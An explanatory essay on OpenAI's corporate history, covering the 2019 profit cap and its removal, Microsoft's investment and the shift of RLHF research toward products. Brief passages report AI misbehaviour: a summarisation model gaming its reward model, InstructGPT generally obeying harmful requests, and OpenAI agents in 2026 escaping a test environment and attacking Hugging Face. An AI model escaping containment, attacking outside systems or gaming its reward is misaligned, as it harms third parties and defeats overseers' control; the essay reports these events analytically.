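An investor receives her share of the profits up to a cap, and OpenAI Nonprofit receives the rest of that share. The real agreements were more complicated, since OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each partner. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the amount invested.

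TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million. Her returns were capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. Suppose her $10 million bought 1% of the profits.

| Total profit distributed | Capped investor | Ordinary shareholder with 1% | OpenAI Nonprofit's gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
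| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |

An investor entitled to 1% of OpenAI's profits until it has distributed $100 billion would receive one cent of each extra dollar up to that point, just as an ordinary shareholder with a 1% stake would. After that she would receive nothing more. In 2019 OpenAI had no product on sale and its investors were far below their caps, so they had the same financial reasons as any shareholder to want products, revenue and speed.

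A cap can make an investor more cautious, but only if returns could plausibly reach it. Suppose OpenAI must choose between a careful plan that is certain to earn $100 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of earning $500 billion or nothing. An ordinary shareholder with a 1% stake would get $1 billion from the careful plan and an average of $2.5 billion from the reckless one, so she would prefer the reckless plan. If her return were capped at $1 billion, the reckless plan would earn her only $500 million on average, so she would prefer the careful one.

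If all the profits were a tenth as large, the careful plan would pay each of them $100 million and the reckless plan $250 million on average, so both would prefer the reckless plan. A cap at this level would therefore not restrain a company that expected tens of billions in profit. A lower cap would have taken effect sooner. At 20 times her investment, the same investor would reach her limit when OpenAI had distributed $20 billion, and OpenAI did expect later rounds to have lower caps.

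Any profit above the caps would go to the charity, so the organisation that controlled the company also had the most to gain from enormous profits. Its directors had a legal duty to use the money for the mission, but a board that hoped to do good on a vast scale would have had its own reason to keep pursuing those profits.

### From other companies' stock to a stake in OpenAI

Before 2019, the stock staff could receive was in Y Combinator or SpaceX, and Altman had wanted their rewards to be unrelated to what they built. OpenAI LP gave them equity whose value depended on OpenAI's results. Employees' returns were also capped, but Brockman and Sutskever did not explain how they would calculate a multiple for people who had invested no money. Newsday (2026) reported that Brockman had invested none and that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion.

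A safety researcher might hold a stake that will be worth $2 million if a new model comes out on time, but $1.8 million if it comes out six months late and a rival releases one first. If she reports a fault that might be serious and the release slips, she loses $200,000, whereas Y Combinator stock would have kept its value. Everyone she works with would also lose 10% of their stake, which would be $3 billion for a manager with a stake as large as Brockman's.

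Most people would still report a clear danger. A financial stake is more likely to matter when the evidence is uncertain, because the cost of a delay is obvious and the harm is only possible. It could affect which tests a researcher runs, how strongly she words her conclusion and how long she argues after a manager disagrees. The same incentive would be stronger for managers deciding which safety projects deserved staff and computing.

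Much safety research doesn't conflict with a financial stake in OpenAI. Work that makes a system more reliable raises its value, and an accident bad enough to ruin OpenAI would ruin everyone's stake. The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that a for-profit company could take even existential risks seriously, because "You can't make money if you're dead." The stake works against safety research mainly when the harm would fall on outsiders or come long after the profits.

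Several of the partnership's terms countered commercial pressure. A researcher could point out that everyone, including her manager, had signed a promise to put the Charter first. Directors with no financial stake could vote for a delay. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". He was answering Musk's complaint of a "bait and switch", so he had reason to stress the safeguards, but the warnings in the contracts are consistent with what he wrote.

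All of these safeguards depended on the board, which could stop a release if it heard about the danger. It had much less influence over which topics researchers chose or how managers set budgets, and those choices determine what safety research exists. In March 2019 the conflict was mostly hypothetical, because OpenAI had no commercial product that a safety finding could delay.

### A sentence missing from the announcement

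On 6 March 2019, five days before the announcement, Altman sent Musk a draft of it. In both the draft and the final version, OpenAI gave assurances that daily work would continue as before and that it would concentrate on new technology instead of commercial products. It also hoped to work out how to earn money only after creating safe AGI. Only the draft added, in brackets, "though we're open to non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim".

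The published post omits this bracket, so readers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI intended to earn nothing until it had built AGI. Four months later OpenAI announced that it would license some of its technology. The deleted words therefore described its plans better than the published text did, and OpenAI expected commercial revenue at least four months before it said so publicly.

The emails don't show who cut the bracketed text or why. The leaders may have found it a distraction, or they may not have settled on licensing. They also had an obvious reason to leave it out, since it weakened the reassurance in the previous sentence. Still, the draft is good evidence that they were thinking about revenue when they told the public that the work was not changing.

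Other edits made the post less frank about OpenAI's finances. In the draft, the leaders admitted that they had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and that they had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but feared it would mean giving up the mission. In the final version, they wrote only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. OpenAI replaced Reid Hoffman with his charitable foundation in the list of investors, which mattered under the new rules because Hoffman sat on the board. It also added a warning that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", which left room to alter the structure later.

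Altman told Musk in the same email that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". This is compatible with a cap of 100 times their investment, because venture capitalists often make investments that will probably fail, hoping that one will pay for the rest. They could accept that OpenAI would probably never pay them and still care a great deal about how much it would pay if it did.

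### Critics and defenders in March 2019

The size of the cap drew the most scorn. An investor would need to earn about 58% a year for ten years to reach the cap of 100 times their investment. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was limited "in name only", and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have met many of the same goals. It compared the offer to a good deal on land on Mars, and concluded that readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's papers.

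Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about charities, mocked the rule that let some directors hold stakes, calling it "partial inurement". Inurement is the legal term for insiders taking a charity's money, which American tax law forbids. The magazine was right that some of the people responsible for the charity could now become rich through a company the charity controlled, though the joke was unfair in one respect, because the investors' money had gone into a separate partnership.

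Sutskever defended the decision on Reddit, writing that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment". OpenAI's accounts show that it spent more in 2018 than donors gave, which supports his point about money. But his argument is about building the most advanced systems, and it does not show that safety research needed investors, except in that safety researchers wanted to work beside those systems.

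Irpan thought the two sides were arguing past each other. People who believed that AGI might come soon saw the partnership as a necessary evil. Many critics understood this reasoning but did not think OpenAI believed it, and saw it as a cover story for staying solvent. Irpan also asked what would stop the cap from rising to 1,000 times later. He mildly approved, partly because he trusted a company that already had an AGI safety team.

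His explanation for that team was that the people who cared most about AI safety, as OpenAI and DeepMind defined it, had gathered at those two laboratories because others there cared about it too. If that is right, the restructuring might have changed little at first, because the same people were still there with the same convictions. Its effects would come gradually, through whom OpenAI hired and what it rewarded.

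Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the change with "everyone involved for more than a year". If "everyone" included staff, OpenAI's researchers knew of the plan by early March 2018, before any of the safety papers written entirely by OpenAI employees appeared. Clark may have meant only directors and donors. Irpan noticed current and former employees on Twitter describing a lot of internal discussion. Those who commented were cautiously supportive, but he warned that unhappy staff might be keeping quiet.

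### How the cap ended

In May 2023 Altman still presented the cap to Congress as a safeguard. He testified that "binding legal commitments" limited the profits of investors and employees, according to the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025). But OpenAI had reportedly already agreed that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 1,000 times after thirteen years, which answers Irpan's question.

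In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control of it. Not for Private Gain opposed the plan and cited reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the cap. It said that capped profits had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

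This explanation is only partly convincing. If investors had expected competition to keep OpenAI's profits below the caps, they would have had little reason to insist on removing them. Their insistence suggests that some thought profits might reach the caps. They may also have wanted ordinary shares because those are easier to value and sell, especially if a company plans to list on the stock market.

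OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. All shareholders now hold the same kind of stock, with no limit on their returns.

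Whether the charity gained or lost from this depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps totaled $100 billion, so that investors and staff took the first $100 billion of profit and the charity took the rest.

| Total profit | Charity's money under the caps | Charity's money with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
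| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The charity does better with a 26% stake than under the capped structure until total profit is about a third higher than the caps. Beyond that, it does worse, and the extra shares would make up only part of the difference. The charity gave up the most in the outcome OpenAI predicted in 2019, in which the company would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its partners.

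Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that in return the charity now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", with a stake worth about $130 billion. Even *Not For Private Gain* (2026) counts the chance to start spending sooner as a benefit.

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise American charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could both have opposed the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. She legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.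 The main commitments are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through special shares called Class N.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
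- Within a year, one more of the Foundation's directors had to stay off the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Under the 2019 contracts, the mission had priority in everything OpenAI did. Since 2025, that strict priority has covered only safety and security. On other matters, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. Only large shareholders can sue if directors neglect the purpose, and according to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case of such a suit in the more than ten years that Delaware's law had existed.

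What counts as "safety and security" therefore matters to a safety researcher. A decision to release a dangerous model presumably counts, but the size of her team's budget might not. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the charity's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave further evidence against Weissman's view in 2026, when he testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. He gave no details of the risks involved, and as an OpenAI board member he had an interest in showing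 that the safeguards worked.

*Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own, which leaves a few part-time directors overseeing a very large company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. That November, California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards.

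In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped start OpenAI's safety research, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. His appointment met the condition for another separate director six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard. The nine directors other than Christiano and Kolter sit on both boards.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). A listing would bring in many more shareholders with no cap on their returns. The Class N shares would let the Foundation keep choosing the company's directors even if it sold its whole 26% (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). The Foundation's board may give those shares up, though it must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days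 before consenting to a change of control.

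## What did Microsoft's 2019 investment add?

In March 2019, OpenAI's first investors accepted that they might never make a profit. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, had reasons to want the deal even if its stake never made money. It needed a customer that would test the limits of its cloud service, and it wanted technology it could sell.

### The terms

The two companies announced the deal separately on 22 July 2019. In its press release Microsoft (2019) listed three commitments.

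- The companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology on Azure.
- OpenAI would move its services to Azure and develop new AI there.
- Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new AI technology to market.

OpenAI promised Microsoft more on computing than on sales. It called Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider" but intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The restriction mattered because the companies' contract later included a clause that could cut Microsoft off from new models if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. They removed the clause in 2026, according to GeekWire.

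Brockman gave Fortune further details that week, Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI LP and could take a seat on the nonprofit's board, but had not yet done so. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. Brockman said, "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," and added that it would refuse any licence contrary to its mission. But he also said that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI, so each refusal would cost OpenAI money it needed.

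Neither company has published how much of the $1 billion was cash. Kahn called it a cash investment and noted that some of it might return to Microsoft as payments for Azure. The Information later reported, from internal data, that the deal "included a lot of Azure credits", which let OpenAI train its models practically for free. Whether OpenAI received cash or credits hardly matters for computing, because it had agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud and would have spent the cash there anyway, but it matters for other expenses, such as salaries, which credits can't cover.

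Other terms, which the companies left out of their announcements, emerged in Musk's lawsuit. According to GeekWire, the deal included an option for a second billion dollars. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 also gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of the limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft could block any of them alone because it had contributed 85%.

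The decisions GeekWire lists do not include research topics or release dates. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request for approval. Still, OpenAI's managers might have avoided proposing things they expected Microsoft to reject.

### How it came about

In August 2017, Microsoft declined to supply the computing for OpenAI's Dota 2 project, and OpenAI took the work to Google. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, liked the publicity that Altman and Musk would bring but told Nadella that he wouldn't "take a complete bath" to get it.

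The following January, according to exhibits reported by PC Gamer, Nadella complained that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware and learning nothing useful for its own work. Kevin Scott wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of graphics processors. He also worried that if Microsoft walked away, OpenAI would go to Amazon and complain about Azure. The licence and the joint supercomputer project in the 2019 deal addressed Nadella's complaint by giving Microsoft access to what OpenAI learned.

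Scott heard about the capped-profit structure later in 2018, at a dinner with Altman in Menlo Park. He testified in 2026 that Altman was then raising $500 million, and that Reid Hoffman was investing and joining OpenAI's board. Hoffman was Scott's friend and already sat on Microsoft's board. Scott also testified that Hoffman was the donor he had in mind in March 2018, when he wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

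On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, in addition to its own data centres. On 6 March 2019, five days before OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, he wrote that OpenAI was "now discussing a multi-billion dollar investment". Both messages are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman did not name the investor, but Microsoft fits well, since it was probably still negotiating over computing and its first billion came with an option for another.

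### Why Microsoft wanted it

Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that the deal puzzled him because Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions. Scott had explained the reason for it in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. He wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while AI laboratories were competing at games, and that he changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

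Scott's example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the template for the larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, but took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott pointed to better answers in Google Search and to Gmail's auto-complete, which he called "scarily good". He judged Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. His email and Nadella's reply are in a court exhibit, Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*. Nadella replied the same day, copying Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and said the email explained why he wanted the deal.

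That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such customers in its own laboratories.

Gates doubted the investment and wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself, according to Nadella's deposition. Nadella and Scott overruled him because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". He said Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce machines away from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported.

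Hood wrote on 14 July that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling computing to OpenAI than from its capped return if OpenAI succeeded. This looked wrong at first, when OpenAI was training its models on credits and bringing in almost no Azure revenue, but in 2025 OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure.

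In the press release, Nadella promised to pursue the partnership "while always keeping AI safety front and center". In these exhibits, he, Scott and Hood gave one another no reasons for the deal that concerned safety. That is weak evidence of indifference, because much of Scott's email is blacked out and Musk's lawyers chose many of the other documents to support their case. The documents show that Microsoft wanted OpenAI for its skill at building large models, and contain no sign that it wanted more safety research or less.

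### From the investor to the researcher

Any effect Microsoft's investment had on OpenAI's safety researchers was indirect. Microsoft's managers did not choose their research topics, but the investment could affect the computers they used, the projects OpenAI's managers favoured, the models they could study and the deadlines they faced.

The companies' announcements show that OpenAI came to depend on one supplier for its cloud computing, but the effect on safety research has to be inferred. Suppose a researcher can spend $100,000 either on processors, to test a method on a large model, or on paying people to hold practice debates. If OpenAI has Azure credits, the processors cost it almost no cash, while the debaters' pay comes out of money it could have spent on salaries. Even if no manager preferred experiments on large models, the credits would therefore favour them over studies that needed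 debaters, such as those Irving and Askell had proposed that February.

The good evidence that OpenAI's staff felt pressure from Microsoft to make products dates from later. In 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In February 2021, while negotiating a further investment of up to $2 billion, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the goal cited most at OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes written at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that figure to justify the next investment.

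None of this testimony is about the safety team. Managers under such a target probably found it easier to justify research that made models fit to sell than research on supervising systems that did not yet exist. Commercial pressure would therefore have helped some safety work and hurt other safety work.

The clearest benefit was larger models. Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. Amodei and Christiano had both argued that safety researchers should work where the most advanced systems were being built. The debate and amplification papers had relied on handwritten digits and number puzzles, partly because no AI system could argue in ordinary language, and a much better language model would help remove that obstacle. It is less certain that OpenAI needed Microsoft to build larger models. OpenAI was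 already renting computing from Google, and in December 2018 Altman thought it had enough money for about two years, so without Microsoft it might still have built them, but later.

There is little evidence of pressure on release dates, and all of it dates from after 2019. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and, when Altman asked for his preference, told him that "sooner is best". ChatGPT was already in use, so the exchange was about billing, not release. By 2022 the companies also had a joint safety committee that reviewed changes to GPT-4, so the partnership had added a check on releases as well as a reason to hurry them. That year, Altman told OpenAI's board that the committee had approved three controversial enhancements, and the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.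 The evidence from 2019 points against such pressure. Four months after the deal, OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model for anyone to use, which gave Microsoft nothing exclusive to sell.

### The merger veto

The contract provides the most direct evidence that the deal affected a safety researcher. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI and start helping it. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that Microsoft could block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

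Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *OpenAI #16* from a New Yorker investigation. In it, Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Tech Brew also reports the demand and the veto. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so he has a reason to tell the story this way. But the June 2019 memo independently supports the claim about the veto, because it lists mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval.

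Eighty per cent is surely too high, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing and shared its research without merging, and its contracts still put the mission first. Even so, from July the veto let one investor prevent a merger, which weakened a public promise. OpenAI had said in its March announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

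The episode shows that Amodei had enough influence to make demands during a billion-dollar negotiation, but not enough to secure the one he cared about most. It also damaged trust. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal was one of the things that alarmed Amodei and his future co-founders at Anthropic.

### Which investment changed more

The two rounds differed in size by more than the announcements suggest. If OpenAI LP counted the whole $1 billion as contributed, Microsoft's 85% share implies total capital of about $1.18 billion, which leaves about $176 million from all the other partners. That is far less than the $500 million Altman had been trying to raise.

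| | March 2019 round | Microsoft, July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main investors | Khosla Ventures, Reid Hoffman's foundation | Microsoft |
| Amount | About $176 million, by the estimate above | $1 billion, with an option for another |
| Cap on returns | 100 times the investment | Not disclosed |
| Share of capital | About 15% | 85% |
| Power over major decisions | Too small a share to block them | Could block them alone |
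| Other known business interests in OpenAI | None published | Azure sales, a licence, catching up with Google |

A cap of 100 times their investment would have limited the first-round investors to about $17.6 billion in total. Any cap above about 18 times its investment would have allowed Microsoft to receive more than that.

The first investors after the March restructuring, Khosla and Hoffman's foundation, supplied a fairly small amount of money on terms that didn't require a quick return, and there is no evidence that they asked for a product, a licence or a date. There is still a case that the restructuring was a larger change than Microsoft's investment. It gave OpenAI's staff equity, which affected them more personally than anything in the Microsoft contract, and without it Microsoft would have had nothing to invest in. But staff would have received equity whoever the first investors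 were.

Microsoft's investment was the larger change in incentives, mainly because Microsoft was in a hurry. A venture capitalist who expects most investments to fail can wait many years for one to succeed. Scott thought Microsoft was years behind Google and losing ground in products already on sale, and only working technology could fix that. OpenAI also expected to need billions more, and Microsoft, as its main investor and cloud provider, was the obvious company to ask. Brockman could truthfully say that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything, but everyone involved knew that licensing its technology to Microsoft would make the next investment easier to get.

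## Was learning from human feedback developed for products?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and later became part of OpenAI's products. The researchers who started it gave safety reasons at the time, when OpenAI had no product that needed it. By January 2021, OpenAI was adapting work on human feedback for paying customers, and from then on it had both commercial and safety reasons to continue. Three papers that applied the 2017 method to language models, from 2019, 2020 and 2022, show this change.

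### When the language work began

OpenAI published the first of these papers in September 2019, six months after the restructuring and eight weeks after Microsoft invested. That date falls in the commercial period, but the work started earlier, according to Christiano (2023), who described his years at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. After the 2017 experiments on games and simulated robots, he planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a trial version on an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, wanting to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to work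 on language models. That team finished its first project in 2019, while others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2.

The language work began in the nonprofit period, but not before the planning for investors. The trial version dates from roughly the months when OpenAI's leaders first agreed on a for-profit company, and Irving formed his team in the year Altman was looking for investors. Christiano had the idea of training AI on human judgments before then, so the hope of attracting investors can't explain why he thought of it, though it might help explain why his managers let a larger team pursue it.

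### The 2019 experiments

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They gave it four tasks: continuing a passage from a book cheerfully, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. The model wrote four responses to each passage, and a contractor from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best. The rest of the method was the same as in 2017, except that the reward model now scored text.

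A language model trained this way can drift into nonsense that happens to score highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the passage, *y* is the model's continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The original GPT-2 would write *y* with probability *ρ*, and the version in training would write it with probability *π*. If the version in training is ten times as likely as the original to write *y*, and *β* is 0.1, the penalty lowers the score by about 0.23 points. Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text wrote "easily easily easily!"

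The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. Contractors then preferred the new model's writing to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. Contractors preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A rule that copied the first three sentences did slightly better with the contractors.

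The researchers thought the human summaries were better. They had told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. A contractor in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries, and found that 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones contained only claims that the text supported. For the original GPT-2, the figure was six of 30 on each source.

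One accident was more relevant to safety than any of the planned results. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text people liked least. The change also reversed the sign of the penalty, and this second reversal kept the text fluent. Contractors had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any contractor stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

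OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) that its motivation was to move safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Debate and amplification both need people and AI systems to exchange complicated ideas in words, and Ziegler and colleagues presented their work as a step towards that. They also called it important from a "capability" perspective and named dialogue as a task for which the method was particularly relevant. OpenAI launched ChatGPT three years later, but in September 2019 the researchers had one model that continued stories in a cheerful tone and another that summarised texts mostly by copying sentences from them, and neither was close to being a product.

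### Better summaries

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts and fixed the copying problem. The team, led by Christiano, this time hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush. The researchers also trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgments. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

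A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 64,832 comparisons wrote summaries that contractors preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback reached about 70%, or 65% after the researchers allowed for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles well, though it had learned to summarise only from Reddit.

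The team also tested what happens when a model is trained too heavily to maximize a reward model's score. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016, occurring in a model that writes English.

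Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about misaligned AI. They reasoned that a false claim in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems would make subtler and more serious mistakes. In its post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI described the project as part of its safety work and gave it the additional short-term aim of testing whether human feedback could improve its models on "useful tasks". OpenAI had opened its API to outside developers three months earlier, so a technique that made a small model better than a large one had an obvious commercial use. Christiano recalls that the team refined the method until it "seemed to be production-ready", and that some members then began applying it in production.

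The research had also become more expensive. In 2017 no experiment needed more than five hours of human judgment. The 2020 project took thousands of hours of contractors' time, and training the larger model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Two or three researchers can do a small project because they believe in it, but one on this scale also needs managers willing to fund it. The researchers' motives therefore explain less of the later work than of the earlier work, even if those motives stayed the same.

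### Customers set the tasks

OpenAI's customers found GPT-3 awkward to use because it continued text instead of following instructions. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who by then co-led OpenAI's alignment team with Ryan Lowe. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang as well, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. The new model, InstructGPT, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

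Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model against the reward model, using 31,000 prompts.

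All the prompts in the third training step, and many in the first two, came from people using the test page for OpenAI's API. Nearly half of the API prompts used for the rankings asked the model to write something. The researchers also tested the models mainly on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3. The final training step took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. That conclusion would be welcome to a company that sells access to models.

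The safety results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3, but it was no less biased. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It also generally obeyed harmful requests. The researchers had allowed this because harm depends on context, and said they planned to train later versions to refuse some instructions.

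Ouyang and colleagues openly said that contractors, researchers and customers had all shaped the model, and that customers might not want what their own users wanted. They gave the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Christiano had used almost the same example in 2018, when he listed the bad goals that competition might train into AI. Companies that might have such goals were now helping to shape models trained with his method.

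| Work | Where the tasks came from | Safety reason given | Practical reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Games and simulated robots | Mismatch between human values and AI objectives | Wider uses of reinforcement learning |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Books, news and Reddit | A step towards debate and amplification | Better language models, especially for dialogue |
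| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit and news | Future mistakes that are harder to spot | Better performance on useful tasks |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Mostly OpenAI's customers | Part of several plans for aligning stronger systems | A more helpful model without the cost of a larger one |

The researchers gave both safety and practical reasons every time. The tasks changed more than the reasons did. Researchers chose them until 2020, but in 2022 most came from customers. The word "alignment" also came to cover more ordinary failures. In 2017 and 2018 it mostly concerned systems that might one day pursue dangerous goals, but in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues called GPT-3 misaligned because it did not follow instructions helpfully and safely. They admitted that work on current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but thought the practical feedback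 justified this.

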